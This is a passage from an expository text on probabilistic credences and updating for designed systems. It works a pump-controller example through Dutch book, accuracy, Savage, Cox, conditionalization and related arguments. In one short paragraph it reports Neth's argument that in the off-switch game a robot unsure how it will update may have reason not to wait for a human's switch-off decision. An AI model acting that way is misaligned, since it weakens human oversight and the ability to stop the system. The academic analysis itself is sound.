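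A graph with the credence in "cracked" on one axis and the credence in "sound" on the other shows why this works for two propositions. The perfectly accurate points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the pairs that satisfy the axioms lie on the line segment between them. The squared error of a pair is its squared distance from the end that matches the truth. Moving from (0.6, 0.6) straight to the segment at (0.5, 0.5) brings the point closer to both ends. No move from a point already on the segment brings it closer to both ends.

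The result depends on how we measure inaccuracy. If we add up the gaps without squaring them, 0.6 and 0.6 score 1 in either case, as do 0.5 and 0.5. For any pair of credences, the absolute errors in the two cases sum to 2, so no pair can have a lower error than another in both. Defenders of the squared error reply that the absolute error is a bad measure because it favors exaggeration. A controller whose credence in a crack is 0.1 would expect a credence of 0 to have the lowest absolute error, but a credence of 0.1 to have the lowest squared error. This reply assumes that credences such as 0.1 and 0.9 are rational, but not that others are irrational.

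The claim that only accuracy matters is also disputable. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of exactly 0.6 in a crack. The pairs that satisfy the axioms and are more accurate than (0.6, 0.6) whether or not there is a crack all assign a crack a credence between 0.49 and 0.51, so they fit that evidence less well. Someone who accepts Joyce's first premise must explain why ignoring evidence is bad only because it leads to inaccuracy.

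Other philosophers have used calibration as the goal instead. No class of valves is 60% cracked and 60% sound, so a credence of 0.6 that a valve is cracked and 0.6 that it is sound cannot both be calibrated. But a calibrated credence can be further from the truth than an uncalibrated one. If the first of 1,000 coin tosses lands heads and the rest land tails, a credence of 0.001 in heads on the first toss is perfectly calibrated, even though an uncalibrated credence of 0.993 is closer to the truth.

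### Credences inferred from preferences

Savage's theorem of 1954 starts from preferences among acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each state of the world. Apart from some technical conditions, its premises are that a rational agent's preferences have these properties:

- The agent can rank any two acts, and its ranking is transitive.
- If two acts have the same outcomes in some states, the agent's preference between them does not depend on what those shared outcomes are.
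- The agent ranks outcomes in the same order in every state.
- Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- The agent can divide the states into events so unlikely that changing an act's outcome on any one of them would not reverse a strict preference.

Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy his postulates ranks acts by expected utility, with a unique probability measure on the states and a utility function that is unique except for its zero and unit. A rational agent's credences, understood as that measure, therefore satisfy the probability axioms.

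The last condition lets us derive numerical credences from preferences. Ten fair coin tosses have 1,024 possible sequences. A controller with credence 0.1 in a crack prefers betting on a crack to betting on any 102 of these sequences, but prefers betting on any 103 of them to betting on a crack. Its credence therefore lies between 102/1,024 and 103/1,024, and more tosses would narrow this interval. The pump's eight histories are too few for this, so a designer who wants to apply the theorem must add something like coin tosses to the model.

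A representation of an agent's preferences need not describe its beliefs. Suppose a second controller has a credence of 0.2 in a crack, rather than 0.1, but values every outcome half as much as the original controller does when the valve is cracked, and 9/8 as much when it is sound. The two controllers rank every act the same way. Running is still worth 0.2 × (−50) + 0.8 × 11.25 = −1. Savage obtains a single measure by assuming that an outcome has the same value in every state, but preferences alone cannot establish this. Some philosophers reply that having a credence of 0.1 is just making choices that are most simply explained by that credence.

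### Plausibilities that combine consistently

In his 1946 theorem, the physicist Richard Cox assumed that a real number expresses how plausible a proposition is given some information. He also assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of A and that of B given A, and that the functions relating these plausibilities are smooth. The theorem does not use bets or preferences.

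Let F be the function for "and". The plausibility of "A and B and C" must be the same whichever "and" comes first, so

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

Under Cox's conditions, the plausibility of "A and B" must follow a product rule on some scale. The assumption about "not A" then gives the sum rule, so rational plausibilities obey the rules of probability after suitable rescaling.

This would not rule out 0.6 and 0.6. Raising every plausibility to the power 1.36 turns 0.6 into 0.5, so the controller might be using a different scale. Its mistake would then be to multiply values by these numbers without first converting them to probabilities.

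Cox's theorem needs strong regularity conditions. In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern constructed a finite example that satisfies Cox's informal assumptions but cannot be rescaled into probabilities. With few propositions, the equation for F applies to only a few triples of numbers, so it doesn't constrain F enough. Cox's defenders reply that a rule for combining plausibilities should work for every problem, including ones with enough propositions for the plausibilities to come arbitrarily close to any value in their range. On this view, the controller's plausibilities would have to fit a rule that also covers possibilities it will never consider.

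### What carries over to a designed system

Some of these objections are weaker for a designed system. If a controller's program multiplies credences by values and chooses the option with the highest total, it evaluates bets as the Dutch book argument assumes, with no aversion to gambling. It can lose value even without a bookmaker. A controller with credence 0.6 that the valve is cracked and 0.6 that it is sound would give up a guaranteed 1 for an option that yields 0.9 in either case, because it computes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.08.

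A designer can also start from the behavior the system should have. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, consider an agent that accepts or rejects offers, each of which lists the reward it would get if a given program were generating its data. They require that:

- the agent accepts an offer exactly when it is willing to reject the reverse offer;
- sums and positive multiples of acceptable offers are acceptable;
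- the agent accepts any offer that cannot lose, and is never willing to reject a guaranteed gain.

They prove that such an agent must act as if it gave each program a weight of zero or more, accepting offers with a positive weighted total and rejecting those with a negative one. The weights become probabilities when scaled to sum to 1. The controller with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 breaks these rules. It would pay 0.55 for a bet on "cracked" and 0.55 for a bet on "sound", so it should accept both together, which guarantees a loss of 0.10. Like the Dutch book argument, the rule about sums assumes that rewards add up.

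Abraham Wald's complete class theorem compares whole policies. As Arbital summarizes it, any rule for acting on observations either matches Bayesian updating from some prior or is strictly dominated by a rule that does. The pump's four policies illustrate this:

| Policy | Expected value if cracked | Expected value if sound |
|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 0 | 0 |
| Always run | −100 | 10 |
| Run only on "ok" | −20 | 9 |
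| Run only on an alarm | −80 | 1 |

Running only on an alarm is worse than running only on "ok" in both conditions, so no prior makes it the best policy. Each of the other three policies is best for some prior. A designer who avoids dominated policies therefore chooses as if they had a prior, but the theorem does not determine which one.

A more ambitious claim is that sufficiently advanced AI will maximize expected utility whether or not anyone designs it to, because others could exploit it if it didn't. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines this claim for systems at least roughly as cognitively capable as humans. The argument relies on a representation theorem whose four axioms are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Bales argues that all three of the argument's premises fail. These are that any agent that violates an axiom can be led through a series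 of trades that guarantees it a loss, that advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way, and that knowing it maximizes expected utility helps to predict what it will do.

The first premise fails for continuity, because an agent can violate continuity without losing for certain. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but always chooses B over a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Given a further assumption about its preferences, it would pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of C, and also to avoid a 0.01% chance, which may be unwise but does not guarantee a loss.

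Bales argues against the second premise by pointing out that company boards operate under fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. To exploit an agent through its preferences, an adversary must know them and be able to offer the right trades. Such an adversary could instead use fraud or threats, which also work on agents that satisfy every axiom. Making an agent satisfy the axioms also takes effort that developers could spend on other abilities, and exact maximization over a detailed set of states is computationally intractable.

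The third premise fails because every behavior fits some utility function. For example, an agent might pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. Its preferences appear cyclic, but it may value a banana most at the time of the first trade, a carrot most at the second, and an apple most at the third. A useful prediction therefore requires independent knowledge of what the system values and what probabilities it assigns.

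Bales accepts the weaker claim that pressure to avoid exploitation will push advanced systems toward approximate maximization, mainly in situations they are likely to meet. Even if true, this would not show that they will have probabilistic credences, because Bales assumes the agent has credences and builds them into the options it ranks. The arguments are better grounds for designing a system with probabilistic credences than for predicting that one will have them.

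### A fair lottery on the integers

Savage's axioms guarantee only a finitely additive measure. Sunehag and Hutter obtain countable additivity by considering only offers whose rewards shrink toward 0 along the list of programs. If the agent must judge every bounded offer, the same requirements also permit measures that are only finitely additive.

De Finetti argued that rationality does not require countable additivity. Suppose a lottery has one ticket for each positive integer, and every ticket is equally likely to win. If each ticket had a positive probability c, any set of more than 1/c tickets would have a probability above 1. So each ticket has probability 0. But some ticket is certain to win, so the probability that some ticket wins is 1, while countable additivity would make it 0 + 0 + … = 0. An agent who believes the lottery is fair must therefore violate countable additivity.

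A Dutch book argument supports countable additivity, even for the infinite lottery. An agent with credence 0 in each ticket would charge nothing for a bet that pays 1 if that ticket wins. If it issued one such bet for every ticket, it would be certain to lose 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Jon Williamson and Kenny Easwaran defend this argument, although it requires infinitely many bets, and hold that the lottery only appears to be a counterexample. Paul Bartha thinks that giving up countable additivity because of the lottery would not seriously threaten its many applications.

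However, it would deprive a decision rule of an important guarantee, that its measure is conglomerable. A measure is conglomerable if the credence in an event always lies within the range of the credences in it given each possible reading. Suppose two pumps, A and B, will each fail on some day, independently, and every day of an endless future is equally likely for each. Given any particular day for A's failure, the credence that B lasts longer is 1, because the credence that B fails on one of the finitely many days up to then is 0. By the same reasoning, given any particular day for B's failure, the credence that B lasts longer is 0. Before anyone learns either day, symmetry suggests a credence of 1/2 that B lasts longer, which lies outside both ranges. Any other credence would lie outside at least one of them.

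Suppose the controller earns 1 for choosing the pump that lasts longer. If it learns A's day, it will choose B after every reading and expect to earn 1. But choosing B after every reading is the same policy as choosing B now, which is worth 1/2. The value of a policy is therefore no longer the average of its values after the readings, so the controller cannot find the best policy by choosing the best action for each reading. If it learned B's day instead, it would choose A whatever that day was, so whoever decides which day to reveal controls the choice.

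Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane proved in 1984 that, under mild conditions, every measure that is finitely but not countably additive is not conglomerable for some countable set of readings. Without countable additivity, the rule also could not use limits to determine the probability of never failing. A drawback of countable additivity is that no prior can treat infinitely many separate hypotheses as equally probable.

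### The agent's prior and the designer's

The arguments so far concern how one party's credences fit together, not whose credences the measure should express. Usually the measure is the agent's prior, which the designer installs and the agent updates on what it observes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that this is the wrong measure for judging the agent's policy, because the agent's prior is part of the algorithm that produces the policy and so part of what an evaluator has to judge. They use the designer's prior instead, and would also allow a third party's.

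Suppose the designer's credence in a crack is 0.1, but the controller's installed prior is 0.01. After an alarm, the controller's credence in a crack is only 0.075, below the 0.091 threshold for stopping the pump, so it always runs the pump. This policy is worth 8.9 by the controller's prior and is the best available. It is worth −1 by the designer's prior, which is worse than leaving the pump stopped with no controller. Every agent that maximizes correctly will rate its own policy as the best, so evaluating the policy by the agent's own prior can never reveal that the prior is bad.

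The designer's and the controller's priors need not match for the policy to be good. A designer could install 0.2 out of caution without changing the policy, since the controller would still run only on "ok". The 0.2 would then be a setting that represents nobody's belief. But if both parties trade, a mismatch can expose them to a joint Dutch book. An outsider could buy a bet on a crack from the controller for 0.01 and sell it to the designer for 0.10. If the designer also bears the controller's losses, the designer would lose 0.09 for certain.

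The purpose of Marklund and colleagues is to separate catastrophic performance from performance that is merely less than optimal. They define two reference values, both averages over the designer's prior. The baseline value is what the designer can expect without any agent. The orthogonal value is the expected value of a very simple course of events that is statistically independent of the designer's preferences. For η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

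V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

In their example, the state of the world is a cell in a 48-by-48 grid. The prior places the best and worst cells at random, so the expected reward of any fixed cell is 0, and so is the orthogonal value. But it places the current state near the best cell, because people have already worked to improve the world, and they continue to do so. With the chosen parameters, the baseline value is about 7.8, and performance of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic. If an agent's own prior did not connect the current state with human preferences, the agent would expect no loss from moving to a random cell.

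The designer's prior covers two kinds of uncertainty. Empirical uncertainty is uncertainty about the world, such as whether the valve is cracked. Specification uncertainty arises when the designer could, given enough time, write a correct specification as a computer program, but does not yet know what that program would be. Marklund and colleagues treat all uncertainty about the reward function as specification uncertainty, because they assume that people can in principle specify their own preferences.

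For example, the pump's designer may not have worked out whether running with a crack is as bad as −100 or −1,000. The policy of running only on "ok" is worth 6.1 in the first case and −11.9 in the second. If the designer gives these values credences of 0.9 and 0.1, the policy is worth 4.3. The performance measure also averages over the policies that the designer might produce, so it evaluates the design process from a point before the designer has thought the problem through.

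It is unclear whether the four arguments apply to specification uncertainty. The axioms require credence 1 in every logical truth, so a designer who satisfies them has drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know. Marklund and colleagues put the transition probabilities, the current state and the reward function in a single probability space. The histories in that space must therefore include specifications that the designer could rule out by reasoning alone.

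## What counts as evidence, and how it changes credences

Under conditionalization, an agent that learns E moves its credence in A to P(A and E)/P(E). The arithmetic is easy once E is fixed, but choosing E is harder. The rule gives the right credences when E meets five conditions:

- E is an event, so it has a probability. The pump controller cannot condition on "the sensor is dead", because none of its eight histories contains a dead sensor.
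- E is true. Conditioning on a false E gives the actual history probability 0, and no later conditioning can raise it again.
- E has positive probability, since the formula divides by P(E).
- E is everything the controller has learned. After an "ok" followed by an alarm, the credence in a crack is 0.165. A controller that conditioned only on the "ok" would put it at 0.024 and run the pump.
- E is one cell of a partition of what the controller might have learned. A partition is a set of events of which exactly one happens.

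*Non-Ideal Decision Theory* (Neth 2023) includes the partition in its definition of learning. In its example of looking at a thermometer, each cell is a possible temperature reading. For the pump, the cells are "alarm" and "ok".

If the possible readings form a partition, the credences after each reading, weighted by the probability of that reading, must average to the prior. For the pump, 0.83 × 0.024 + 0.17 × 0.47 ≈ 0.1. This makes mistakes easy to detect. For example, a controller that expects every possible message to lower its credence in a crack has misidentified what it will learn.

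### Accuracy and bets over time

Greaves and Wallace (2006) prove in *Justifying conditionalisation* that, under certain conditions, conditionalization is the only updating rule that maximizes expected epistemic utility. Epistemic utility is the value of holding particular credences when the world is in a particular state, and accuracy is the standard example.

For the pump, an updating rule sets a credence in a crack of x after "ok" and y after an alarm. By the controller's prior, the expected squared error of the rule is

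0.02(1 − x)² + 0.81x² + 0.08(1 − y)² + 0.09y².

The terms in x are lowest at x = 0.02/0.83 = 0.024 and the terms in y at y = 0.08/0.17 = 0.47, which are the conditional probabilities. The expected error is then 0.062, compared with 0.09 for a controller that keeps its credence at 0.1 after either reading.

The general proof has the same structure. It assumes that the measure of accuracy is strictly proper, which means that expected accuracy calculated with any probability measure is higher for that measure than for any other credences. Within a cell E, the prior probabilities of the histories are proportional to their probabilities given E, so P(· | E) has the highest expected accuracy there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* establishes this for a single E. Summing over the cells shows that the whole rule has the highest expected accuracy. *Accuracy-based argument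 for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out an earlier argument by Peter Brown that uses the same sum with the utility of actions in place of accuracy.

The proof adds up the cells, so it requires them to form a partition. Each history then belongs to exactly one cell, and its whole probability counts toward one credence. If two messages could both be true in the same history, that history's probability would have to be divided between them according to how often each is sent, and the contents of the messages do not determine that frequency.

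The argument also evaluates the rule before the reading comes in, so it doesn't explain why the controller should still follow the rule afterward. *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) defends an argument by Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew that addresses this. After learning E, the agent keeps its old probabilities but counts only the histories in E when it computes expected accuracy. After an alarm, the pump controller would minimize 0.08(1 − y)² + 0.09y² and get 0.47 again. A critic could reply that this method already includes most of what conditionalization requires, because it drops the histories outside E and keeps the relative weights of the others.

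*An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2018) compares combinations of a prior and an updating plan, and looks for those that another combination beats in every case. This comparison doesn't rely on the agent's own expectations.

The other well-known argument is a Dutch book that unfolds over time, which the philosopher David Lewis devised. Suppose the controller plans to adopt a credence of 0.2 in a crack after an alarm, instead of 0.47. A bookmaker who knows the plan offers three trades, each at a price the controller considers fair at the time:

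1. Before the reading, the bookmaker sells the controller a bet that pays 1 if the valve is cracked. The price is 0.47, with a refund if the reading is "ok".
2. Also before the reading, the bookmaker sells the controller a bet that pays 0.27 on an alarm, for 0.17 × 0.27 = 0.046.
3. After an alarm, the bookmaker buys back the bet on a crack for 0.20.

After "ok", the controller gets its refund but loses the 0.046 it paid for the bet on an alarm. After an alarm, it loses 0.27 on the bet it bought and sold back and wins 0.27 on the alarm, so its net loss is again 0.046. If it planned to move to a credence above 0.47, the bookmaker would reverse the two trades in the bet on a crack. He would still sell the controller a bet on an alarm, which would pay the difference between the planned credence and 0.47.

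The scheme works because the bookmaker gives a refund exactly when there is no buyback. If an alarm could sound without the controller learning of it, there would be neither a refund nor a buyback, and the bookmaker could lose.

If a controller conditionalizes, a bookmaker with no more information than the controller cannot guarantee a profit by betting against it. The controller's price for a bet after each reading equals its present price conditional on that reading, so every planned trade has an expected value of 0 under its prior. This assumes that the controller knows it will conditionalize. Neth shows that an agent unsure how it will update can make a series of choices that guarantees a loss, and argues that such choices are not always irrational.

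### When evidence forms a tree

Both arguments assume that the agent's possible evidence consists of events in a probability space. In *A Parsimonious Theory of Evidence-Based Choice*, Borhani and Green (2018) assume only a set of possible states of evidence, some more specific than others, and a plan that assigns an act to each state. They then ask when a plan could have come from maximizing expected utility, given some probability measure and some utilities.

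In the main example, someone tosses two coins and gives the agent censored reports of the form "at least m heads and at least n tails". The agent starts with no information. It may next learn that there is at least one head, or at least one tail. Finally, it learns whether the coins show two heads, two tails, or one of each.

The agent can reach "one of each" from either "at least one head" or "at least one tail", so these states do not form a tree, where only one route leads to each state. Borhani and Green compare the coins to a paleontologist's count of skeletons from two human species, where finds made in different orders can give the same totals.

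A natural requirement on plans is that an agent should choose an act now if it would choose that act after every possible next piece of evidence. Borhani and Green call this immediate-dominance consistency. It resembles Savage's sure-thing principle, which he illustrated with a businessman who would buy a property whichever party won an election and so should buy it before the result is known.

An agent that maximizes expected utility can violate this requirement when the evidence is not a tree. Suppose two coins both land heads with probability 2/7, both land tails with probability 2/7, and land one of each with probability 3/7. The agent wins 1 if it correctly guesses whether the coins match. With no report, it guesses that they match, because that has probability 4/7. If it learns that there is at least one head, the probability that they differ is (3/7)/(5/7) = 3/5, so it guesses that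 they differ. The same happens if it learns that there is at least one tail. Its credence in a mismatch therefore rises from 3/7 to 3/5 whichever report it receives, which would be impossible if the reports formed a partition.

A plan can also meet the requirement even when no probabilities and utilities fit it. In another of Borhani and Green's examples, the agent chooses b over c given at least one head and given two tails, but chooses c over b given at least one tail and given two heads. Each pair of conditions covers every outcome without overlapping, so the first pair of choices implies that b has a higher expected utility than c overall, and the second implies the reverse.

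Borhani and Green prove that neither problem arises for a finite tree, where a plan fits some probability measure and utilities exactly when it satisfies immediate-dominance consistency. One direction holds because an act that is best in every cell of the partition is also best when the cells are added up. For the other direction, they construct a probability space with a point for every choice the plan rejects. The probabilities shrink so quickly that each point outweighs all the points further down the tree combined. They extend the result to infinite trees with countable branching.

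The theorem shows only that suitable probabilities and utilities exist. They need not be unique, and an act's utility may depend on the state, so an observer could not infer the agent's credences from its plan. But a designer can easily meet the tree condition. Each interaction history extends only one history that is one step shorter, so the evidence forms a tree if the controller remembers every reading in order, but may not if it stores only running totals.

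### How someone selected the message

Suppose an operator relays the sensor's readings to the pump's controller. He dislikes alarms, so after each one he takes another reading until he gets an "ok", and he passes on only that. If the sensor's errors are independent from one reading to the next, it will eventually read "ok" with probability 1 even when the valve is cracked, so the controller receives the same message whatever the valve's condition. The credence in a crack should therefore stay at 0.1, and the pump should stay off.

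A controller that treats the message as a single ordinary reading conditions on the wrong event. It lowers its credence in a crack to 0.024, computes a value of 7.35 for running the pump, and runs it, although the actual expected value is −1. A bookmaker who knew the operator's habit could sell this controller a bet on a crack for 0.10 every morning and buy it back for 0.024 after the message.

The message would carry some information if the operator gave up after a fixed number of readings. With a limit of three, he gets an "ok" with probability 0.488 from a cracked valve and 0.999 from a sound one. The credence in a crack after the message is then 0.051, and the expected value of running the pump is 4.3. The controller should run the pump after an "ok" if the limit is ten readings or fewer and stop it if the limit is higher. If the operator also reported how many alarms came before the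 "ok", the controller could reconstruct the full sequence of readings and condition on it.

We can measure the strength of a message without using a prior. Halpern and Pucella, in *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence*, treat evidence as a function from prior to posterior credences. The weight that an observation gives to a hypothesis is

w = P(observation | hypothesis) / the sum of P(observation | h) over all the hypotheses h.

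An alarm has a weight of 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 for a crack, and an honest "ok" has a weight of 0.2/1.1 = 0.18. The persistent operator's "ok" has a weight of 1/2 for each hypothesis, so it leaves every prior unchanged. Halpern and Pucella suggest such weights for systems that detect intruders on a computer network, where there may be no reasonable prior for whether a user is an intruder. The weight is not a probability of the hypothesis, and computing it still requires knowing how the message came about.

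A message can also mislead when it is accurate and the controller understands its content. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. The contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat. Conditioning on "the car is not behind door 3" gives doors 1 and 2 a probability of 1/2 each. But the host had to open door 3 if the car was behind door 2, whereas he could have opened door 2 or door 3 if it was behind door 1. If he chooses at random in that case, door 2 has a probability of 2/3, and the contestant should switch.

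Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, explain such puzzles by distinguishing two probability spaces. The naive space contains only the possible states of the world, here the three positions of the car. The sophisticated space also contains what the agent would observe in each state. Conditioning in the sophisticated space is correct. Conditioning in the naive space on the content U of a message gives the same result exactly when

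P(message U | w) is the same for every state w in U that has positive probability.

Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random. Coarsening replaces the exact state with a set that contains it, and the choice of set must give no information about the state beyond the fact that it is in the set.

The pump's operator can violate the condition without sending anything false. Suppose he takes exactly two readings and reports one of them with its number. If the readings differ, he reports the "ok", and if they are the same, he reports the first. Naive conditioning is correct for the message "first reading: ok", because he sends it whenever it is true. But he sends "second reading: ok" only if the first reading was an alarm. Naive conditioning on "the second reading is ok" again gives 0.024, but the correct credence is 0.165, at which running the pump is worth −8.1. If the operator had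 tossed a coin to choose which reading to report, naive conditioning would have been correct for every message.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition holds for every probability distribution only if the possible messages do not overlap. If there are two possible messages, it can hold for both only if the probability that both are true is 0 or 1. It therefore cannot hold for both messages in the Monty Hall puzzle or the three prisoners puzzle. In the three prisoners puzzle, two of the three will be executed, and a jailer who knows which two tells prisoner a the name of another prisoner who will die. Naive conditioning lowers a's credence in his own execution from 2/3 to 1/2 whichever name he hears. However the jailer chooses which name to give, 1/2 cannot be correct for both names, because a's credence, averaged over the names he might hear, must remain 2/3.

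The condition holds if the choice of sensor is independent of the state of the world and the chosen sensor's possible readings form a partition. For this reason, it often holds in statistical problems with missing data. But no one can test it from the messages alone, because any observed message frequencies are compatible with some distribution that satisfies it. A pump controller with a log full of "ok" messages could not determine from the log whether someone had selected them.

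Building the sophisticated space can be difficult, because the designer must list the possible messages and give each one's probability in every state. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) considers how to update when the selection mechanism is unknown. In the Monty Hall puzzle, suppose the contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 3. Let q be the probability that the host opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1. The probability that the car is behind door 1 is then q/(1 + q), which is at most 1/2. Switching is therefore never worse than staying, even if the contestant doesn't know q.

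### The value of a free reading

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free information before it decides. Let b be the best act without the information. Because the possible readings form a partition,

EU(b) = Σ P(E) × EU(b | E) ≤ Σ P(E) × max EU(a | E),

where the sum runs over the readings E and the maximum over the acts a. The left side is the value of deciding now. The right side is the value of looking first, because the agent can then choose a different act for each reading.

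For the pump, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.83 × 7.35 + 0.17 × 0 = 6.1, so the reading is worth 6.1 to the controller. The two sides are equal when the same act is best after every reading. If the prior for a crack were 0.01, the controller would run the pump after either reading, so the reading would be worth nothing.

The guarantee applies to the average outcome, calculated with the agent's own prior. An "ok" reading from a cracked valve, which has a probability of 0.02, still leads the controller to a loss of 100 that it would have avoided by not looking. The theorem also assumes that looking changes only what the agent knows. If taking a reading put pressure on the valve, it could make a crack more likely.

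Naive conditioning invalidates the guarantee. The agent with the two coins wins with probability 4/7 if it guesses immediately. If it first receives a free and true report, whether of at least one head or at least one tail, it guesses that the coins differ and wins with probability only 3/7.

Neth shows that the theorem also fails for an agent that doubts it will conditionalize. For example, a teacher who expects students' earlier grades to influence the marking may reasonably prefer to mark papers without seeing the names.

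Suppose the prior for a crack in the valve is 0.05. Running the pump without a reading is worth 4.5, and running it only after an "ok" reading is worth 7.55. Suppose also that a fault sometimes makes the controller use a prior of 0.5 instead. When this happens, its credence in a crack after "ok" is 0.18, so it stops the pump after either reading and earns 0. If the probability of this happening is above 0.40, the controller should refuse the free reading and run the pump.

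Neth applies this to the off-switch game, a proposal for keeping AI systems under human control. A robot can act immediately or first let a human decide whether to switch it off. The human's decision gives the robot information about whether the act is good, so Good's theorem favors waiting. But a robot that is unsure how it will respond to evidence may have a reason not to wait.

### Uncertain evidence

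Sometimes a system's observation makes no event certain. Suppose a camera reads the sensor's alarm lamp through dirty glass, and the controller's credence that the lamp is lit rises from 0.17 to 0.7. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for this case. If experience changes the credences in the cells B₁, B₂, … of a partition to q₁, q₂, …, then

new credence in A = q₁ × P(A | B₁) + q₂ × P(A | B₂) + …

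For the pump, this gives 0.7 × 0.47 + 0.3 × 0.024 = 0.34, so the controller should stop. It should run only if its credence in an alarm is below 0.15. Ordinary conditionalization is the special case in which one of the new credences is 1.

Jeffrey's rule assumes that the observation leaves the probability of A given each cell unchanged. This fails if a leak from the valve fogged the glass, because the poor view is then evidence of a crack, apart from what it shows about the lamp. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the rule gives the right answer in the naive space exactly when a generalized version of coarsening at random holds.

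Jeffrey's rule also does not specify where the 0.7 comes from. An image classifier trained on equal numbers of lit and unlit lamps might output 0.7 for this picture, which means the picture is 7/3 times as probable if the lamp is lit as if it is unlit. Combined with the controller's credence of 0.17 in an alarm, this gives new credences of 0.32 in an alarm and 0.17 in a crack. Entering 0.7 directly in Jeffrey's rule would make the credence in a crack twice as high as that, because it would replace the controller's prior for an alarm with the classifier's.

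Some messages give only a conditional credence, rather than new credences for the cells of a partition. In a puzzle by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a soldier named Judy Benjamin is lost in a region with a Blue half and a Red half. Each half contains a headquarters area and a second area, and she thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four. She then hears by radio that if she is in Red, the odds are 3:1 that she is in its headquarters area.

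A common proposal is to adopt the new measure q that satisfies the message and has the smallest relative entropy to the old measure p, defined as

D(q‖p) = Σ q(ω) log(q(ω)/p(ω)).

This is never negative, and it is 0 only if q and p are the same. Minimizing it raises Judy's credence in Blue from 0.5 to 0.53. Her credence in Blue rises for any stated odds except 1:1, which leave it unchanged. She could therefore predict before hearing the odds that her credence in Blue would not fall and would probably rise, which conditioning on a partition does not permit. Grünwald and Halpern cite a proof by Teddy Seidenfeld that conditioning in a sophisticated space cannot reproduce this answer. They consider it more intuitive for her credence in Blue to remain 0.5.

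### Evidence with probability zero

If a sensor reports a voltage as an exact real number, each voltage may have probability 0, which leaves the ratio formula undefined. Statisticians use probability densities instead. Suppose the voltage has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centered on 2 for a cracked valve and on 0 for a sound one. At a reading of 2, the density for a cracked valve is e² ≈ 7.4 times the density for a sound one. The odds of a crack rise from 1:9 to 7.4:9, which is a credence of 0.45.

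When a controller learns something that had prior probability zero, its new credences can depend on which quantity it measured. Suppose a pump's inlet and outlet pressures, X and Y, are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the controller learns that they are equal. If it learned this from a gauge for the difference X − Y, the probability that X exceeds 1/2 is 1/2. If it learned this from a gauge for the ratio X/Y, the probability is 3/4.

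The answers differ because the gauges narrow the possible pressures to the line X = Y in different ways. Pairs of pressures with a difference close to 0 form a strip of constant width around the line. Pairs with a ratio close to 1 form a wedge that widens as the pressures increase, so the wedge includes more of the high pressures. This is a version of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, which originally concerned a random point on a sphere, where the point is known to lie on a particular great circle. The point is uniformly distributed along the circle if we treat the circle as an equator, but more likely to be far from the poles if we treat it as a line of longitude.

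Kolmogorov's solution was to define conditional probability relative to a random variable instead of a single event. A regular conditional probability assigns a probability measure P(· | x) to each possible reading x, such that for every event A and every event B about the reading,

P(A and B) = the average of P(A | x) over the readings x in B, multiplied by P(B),

whenever P(B) > 0. Such a rule exists for all the spaces that engineers normally use. It is unique except on a set of readings with total probability 0, so it does not fix the answer for any single reading of probability 0. Two versions of the rule that differ only on such a set give every policy the same expected utility.

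A gauge's possible readings form a partition, so the paradox is another case in which the event alone does not determine the right credences. Real gauges also have limited resolution. "The difference is within 0.01 of 0" and "the ratio is within 0.01 of 1" are different events with positive probabilities, so ordinary conditionalization applies to both.

Densities do not help an agent that learns something it had ruled out. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) describes an anesthesiologist who is certain, because of an error in the chart, that a patient's stomach is empty. If she gives "the patient has eaten" probability 0, the ratio formula does not define her new credences when she learns that the patient has eaten.

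They therefore take conditional probability as basic, following Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi. A Popper–Rényi function μ(A | B) satisfies these axioms:

- μ(A | A) = 1.
- μ(A or B | C) = μ(A | C) + μ(B | C) if A and B have no history in common, unless μ(· | C) is 1 for every event.
- μ(A and B | C) = μ(A | B and C) × μ(B | C).

Such a function can have a well-defined value given B even if B initially has probability 0. Suppose the pump's display can show "fault", but the controller gave this event probability 0. The designer could set the credence in a crack given "fault" to 0.5, and the controller would then stop the pump. But no other probability in the model implies 0.5, and the axioms also permit 0.01. They even permit a function that assigns 1 to every event given "fault", including both "cracked" and "sound", which is useless for a decision. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen mention two alternatives.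 One gives such events infinitely small probabilities. The other uses a ranked list of measures, in which a lower-ranked measure is used when the higher ones give the evidence probability 0.

### Decisions that partial information cannot correct

Evidence can also be a fact about objective probabilities, such as the share of valves of one make that are cracked. *Uncountably many conditionally inaccessible decisions exist in every finite probability space* (Zalán Gyenis, Miklós Rédei and Leszek Wroński, May 2026) studies agents that learn such facts.

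The agent has a prior p, while the objective probabilities are p*. It learns the true value p*(B) for each cell B of a partition and updates by Jeffrey's rule. The partition must have at least two cells, and at least one cell must contain more than one state, so the agent never learns p* completely. An objectively correct decision is conditionally inaccessible if every such partition leaves the agent either indifferent or preferring the wrong act.

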